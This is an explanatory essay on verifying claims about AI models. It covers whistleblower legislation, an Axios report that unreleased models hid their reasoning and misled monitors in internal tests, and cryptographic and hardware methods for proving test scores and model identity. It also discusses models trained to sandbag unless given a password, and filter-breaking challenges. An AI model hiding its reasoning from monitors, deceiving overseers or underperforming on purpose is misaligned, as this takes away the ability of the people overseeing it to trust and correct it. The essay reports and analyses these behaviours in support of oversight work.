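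Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed in June 2026 that it had not moved since going to committee. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means it was filed for possible later use, not rejected.

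Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may have done more to interest Congress than either text. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that Coxon's departure was the main reason for talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill. The draft would let the government block unsafe models, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that it would also override state AI laws. Those could include SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, unless the bill made an exception.

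### The Axios report on unreleased models

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee who talks to a reporter, which helps explain why the sources for the Axios report of 24 November 2026 were anonymous. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

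The companies did not address most of this in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that employees are worried or that the models are hard to control. But companies often refuse to discuss unreleased products, so the lack of a denial doesn't confirm either claim.

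A reader can be fairly confident that a serious disagreement exists, because named people had said similar things in public. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

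There is also public evidence that companies keep stronger models to themselves and sometimes lose control of them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which it had no plans to sell. Anthropic called the model a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller jump than the one to Mythos, so the sources' phrase "far more powerful" must refer to something newer or be an exaggeration. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Mythos 5, so they make the sources' account of newer models more plausible but don't confirm it.

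The number of sources is weak evidence of how many employees share their fears. If 1% of Anthropic's 3,000 employees would describe the company's models as uncontrollable whatever the evidence, a reporter could find 30 of them. Some of Mills's sources work outside the companies, and several may have been describing the same alarming test. If two dozen people all heard about one test, their accounts are much weaker evidence than if each person had seen a different test.

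Readers also don't know which models the sources meant, how often those models hid their reasoning, or in what tests. These details matter because a model that researchers trained to deceive its monitors is much less worrying than one that learned to do so on its own. The sources' claim that executives might put profit ahead of safety is even harder to check, because it is a prediction about a decision that may not have been made yet.

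People with access could check some of these claims. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask for the tests in which models hid their reasoning, now that they know to ask. The public may also learn something from the timing of Anthropic's releases. Its internal models are on average about eleven weeks ahead of its public ones, so at that pace it would release something as strong as its November models by about mid-February 2027. If it doesn't, the sources' account will look more likely, although the company might also be holding the model back to keep its lead.

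## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

Readers of the Axios report had to trust anonymous people who knew about the models. Cryptographers have found ways to prove some claims about a secret without revealing it, so readers don't have to take as much on trust. These methods work much better for narrow claims, such as which model produced an answer, than for the claim that a model is safe.

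### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret document now and the document itself later. Anyone can then hash the document and confirm that the company did not alter it in between. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

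Scientists once used anagrams to record a discovery without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent out a string of scrambled letters to record that he had seen Saturn as three bodies. The weakness of anagrams is that the same letters can make more than one message. Kepler rearranged Galileo's letters into a sentence about Mars having two moons.

A hash can reveal a document that is easy to guess. If a company hashed either "the model passed" or "the model failed", anyone could hash both sentences and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

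Anthropic has used hash commitments for undisclosed software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so describing them would help attackers. Instead, they published hashes of documents containing some of their findings. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

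In May Anthropic added the public ledger that VulnCheck later examined. The ledger listed 7,349 commitments on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic does not say how many it has opened, but the advisories on the page name at least 98 separate findings. VulnCheck's count of 217 entries marked as fixed may be closer to the true number, because in June the fixed entries were the ones with public details. Anthropic had therefore opened perhaps 1% to 3% of its commitments. Developers had repaired more flaws than that suggests, since Anthropic counted 629 repaired out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%.

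Many more commitments should probably have been open by then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. If the 135-day limit applied to all of them, it ran out on 4 October. The April promise strictly covered only the hashes in that article, and some of the 1,596 reports later turned out to be duplicates or mistakes. But according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, outside firms or Anthropic had validated 467 of them before sending them, still more than twice 217. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, had complained in June that ten findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that Anthropic's disclosure policy contradicted itself about how soon after a repair it would publish the details.

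Anthropic may have good reasons for waiting, since an unrepaired flaw is still dangerous after 135 days. But an unopened commitment gives the public no evidence that the flaw exists.

Anthropic takes the ledger's "date committed" from its own records and says that it can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash, so proving when a commitment appeared requires a copy of the page that an outsider saved at the time.

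A dishonest company could publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a partial defence. Anthropic never deletes a hash, and it marks the ones it withdraws so readers can count them. Readers still can't learn what a prediction was if Anthropic withdrew it before revealing it.

A hash shows only that a document is unchanged. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, a programmer can test whether it is true by running the attack on the old version of the software, but nobody could test an old staff survey that way. Publishing hashes would still improve risk reports with little effort. Anthropic could publish a separate hash for each passage it cut from METR's assessment, and reveal each passage when it stopped being useful to rivals. Readers would then know that nobody had rewritten the awkward passages.

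### Checking a warhead without learning its design

To prove anything with a commitment, the owner eventually has to reveal the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) applied it to disarmament.

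Under a treaty that limits warheads, inspectors need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead and not a dummy. An image of its inside would show this, but would also reveal the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons through each one, and detectors on the far side count how many get through at each position. Those counts would form an image, so the owner hides them by secretly preloading each detector with a count before the test. The owner chooses these counts so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total.

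Suppose the agreed figure is 5,000, and a genuine warhead lets 2,000 neutrons through at one position. The owner preloads that detector with 3,000. At a denser position 800 get through, so the owner preloads 4,200. The inspector reads about 5,000 at every position and learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed metal at the first position, 2,300 neutrons might get through, for a total of 5,300.

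Neutron counts vary by chance. Their standard deviation here is about 71, the square root of the expected count, so an excess of 300 is about four standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large at a given detector roughly once in 100,000 tests, so an inspector with several hundred detectors would rarely raise a false alarm.

The owner has to vary the preloads randomly in the same way. If the preload were exactly 3,000 every time, only the 2,000 real neutrons would vary, and the total would have a standard deviation of 45 instead of 71. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could calculate the hidden count from that standard deviation.

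The owner could also try to cheat by preloading one set of detectors to suit a dummy. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object. Half the time, the set meant for the dummy will end up behind the reference warhead and give the wrong totals. The chance of getting away with it falls to one in 32 after five rounds and about one in 1,000 after ten. A failed test does reveal information, since the inspector can learn from a total of 5,300 where the object differs and by how much, but an owner with genuine warheads doesn't have to worry about that.

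In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the method in a laboratory, using steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. Their detectors formed visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so neither side had to worry about hidden electronics. The team could tell when someone had changed the arrangement of the cubes. In 2018 a group at MIT tested a related method that identifies particular isotopes with a beam of high-energy photons and uses a foil of secret composition to hide the amounts. The group tested stand-ins rather than real warheads, and the method distinguished them from fakes.

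The method can't establish that the reference warhead is genuine. If the owner supplies a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy will pass. Glaser and his colleagues suggested that the inspector pick the reference at random from missiles in service, because a country is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on for defence. Inspectors would then have to guard the warhead until the test without looking inside it. This is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about the owner's motives and on good seals and guards, as well as on the mathematics.

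### Proving which model gave an answer

An AI company can use what researchers call provable inference to prove that a model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. The company commits to the weights by publishing a fingerprint of them, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it.

Outside evaluators need a proof of this kind because they can't otherwise tell whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting, describes this check as one of the uses that interested participants most, since a test result may no longer apply once a company modifies the model. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed extending the proofs to test scores. A developer would run a secret model on a set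 of questions, prove that the model produced each answer, and publish the proofs with the score.

Until recently, this was far too slow for a large model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November. The company built it with researchers from universities including EPFL and MIT, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

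| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Cost of proving | About 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model normally |
| Size of one proof | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
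| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that much of the speed comes from proving only the parts of the model that handle each token, about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters. A model that used more of its parameters at once would take more computation to prove.

This method is already practical for some tests. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, and each question with its answer takes up 1,000 tokens. Proving the whole exam would take about two and a half hours on one chip, which would cost less than $10 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. A reader would have to download 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them one after another, but only one reader needs to do it.

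The limit of 1,024 tokens (about 750 words) is a bigger obstacle because it rules out the tests that reveal most about dangerous abilities. In those tests, a model works on its own for hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

Proving every answer a company sells would also be too expensive, but the company could prove a random sample, because FlashProve works on answers the model has already given. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the company's computing bill. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 1,000 answers would almost certainly include at least one of them. The company would have to serve exactly the version of the model it had committed to, down to the rounding of the weights.

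The mathematics also has to match the program. Claude helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs a computer can check, according to Constantin. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that the technical paper, the checked proofs and the running code all describe the same thing. The system has two programs for checking answers, a fast one and a slow one with stronger guarantees, and they agreed on every test. The program that makes the proofs has no such guarantees. A mistake there could leak information about the weights, which is a risk for the company, but it shouldn't let a false proof through, since the checking program would reject it.

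Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to use it. Until one does, the public can use it only to check models whose weights are already public.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check the signature and learn which program is running, a process called attestation. In an attestable audit, the company sends encrypted weights into the sealed area and the evaluator sends encrypted test questions. The chip runs the test and releases only a signed score.

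This kind of proof could suit the nuclear tests of Claude, where the National Nuclear Security Administration could not show Anthropic its secret questions. Neither side would have to show the other anything, and readers could check that an agreed program had produced the score. The agency would still have to agree to publish the score.

In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built the prototype described in *Attestable Audits* and used it to run standard safety tests on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its sealed area used ordinary processors, which are slow for AI. Nvidia's H100 chip also has a sealed mode, and researchers at the cloud company Phala found in 2024 that this mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. FlashProve takes at least 70 times as much computation as ordinary use, so sealed hardware needs far less, and it can handle long tests.

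But it requires more trust, because readers have to rely on the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and protected its keys, and somebody has to inspect the test program. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's own description of the H100's protections excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". In October 2025 researchers carried out such an attack with equipment worth less than $1,000. They attached it between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, and could then forge attestations.

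Cloud customers can reasonably accept this risk, because a stranger would have to get into the data centre. The risk matters much more in a safety audit, where the company under examination may own the data centre. An auditor could keep the machine at a neutral site, but the company would then have to let its encrypted weights leave its premises.

### Proving that a withheld method works

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a result it considered too dangerous to publish. Its quantum computing researchers had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the type of encryption that protects Bitcoin. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They kept the design secret but published a proof that they had one of the stated size and that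 it gave correct answers on thousands of test inputs.

The proof covered only part of the headline claim. It showed how many operations the design needed, but the number of physical qubits also depended on how well engineers could correct errors in a machine nobody had built. Google published its assumptions about error correction, so other physicists could debate them without seeing the design.

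A few weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits produced a valid-looking proof that it had an even better design, though it had no such design. It had exploited mistakes in the program that Google used to check designs. Google corrected the program, and its own result was unaffected. The cryptography had worked as intended, but it proved only that a faulty program had reported a pass. An outsider could discover the mistakes only because Google had published the program.

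A public challenge is an older way to prove that a secret method works, and it needs no new cryptography. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia had a secret method for solving cubic equations. A rival, Antonio Maria Fiore, set him 30 such equations, and Tartaglia solved them all. Checking his answers required only arithmetic, and nobody learned the method from them.

The same approach works for codes. Outsiders can create a new encryption key, publish the public half and challenge the owner of a secret attack to find the private half. Anthropic and OpenAI could have demonstrated their undisclosed findings this way, although attackers would then have known which code to examine.

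Challenges also suit claims about what an unreleased model can do. If outsiders write new problems and set a deadline, the company can't pick a problem its model is likely to solve. The company should also agree in advance to publish its failures. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, readers would still have to trust the company about how much its staff had helped. Provable inference could eventually show which words came from the model.

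A company can test its safeguards by challenging the public to break them. In February 2025 Anthropic invited people to get past filters that blocked questions about chemical weapons. In less than a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one using a single technique throughout. This disproved any claim that the filters were unbreakable. If nobody had succeeded, the result would have been harder to interpret, because people who knew how to break the filters might have kept their methods secret.

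### What a proven test score leaves open

A valid proof can establish that a particular set of weights got a particular score on a particular test, but it doesn't make the test any better. If a hacking exam contains only easy questions, a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can carry out real attacks. If the exam requires knowledge that real attackers can look up, a low score may be falsely reassuring.

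The model might also be capable of more than its score shows. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. A company could truthfully prove that such a model got a low score, even though the model could do better. The researchers found that a little extra training on good answers usually brought the hidden ability back. Outsiders would need the weights to try this, or the company would have to do the training and prove that it had done it properly.

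Companies can also choose which results to prove. Suppose a model passes a safety test only 10% of the time. If the company runs the test 20 times, the model has an 88% chance of passing at least once, and the company could publish a valid proof of that run alone. To help prevent this, the company could use hash commitments to fix the test, the number of runs and the pass mark before starting, and then prove every result.

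A fingerprint of the weights may not cover the whole product. If the safeguards that distinguish Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Mythos 5.2 are separate programs, the two could have identical fingerprints even though one will help with hacking and the other won't. To show that customers get the safeguards, the company would have to include the filters and hidden instructions in what it commits to, and prove that it used them for each answer.

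The hardest thing to prove is that a company isn't using some other model. A proof about a public model doesn't cover a stronger one that the company has never fingerprinted and uses only for its own research. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use provable inference to confirm that a company's chips were running approved models. They would need a reliable count of the chips and would have to account for what each one did. A company with 100,000 chips that could account for 97% of their work would still have the equivalent of 3,000 chips unaccounted for, more than enough to run a secret model.
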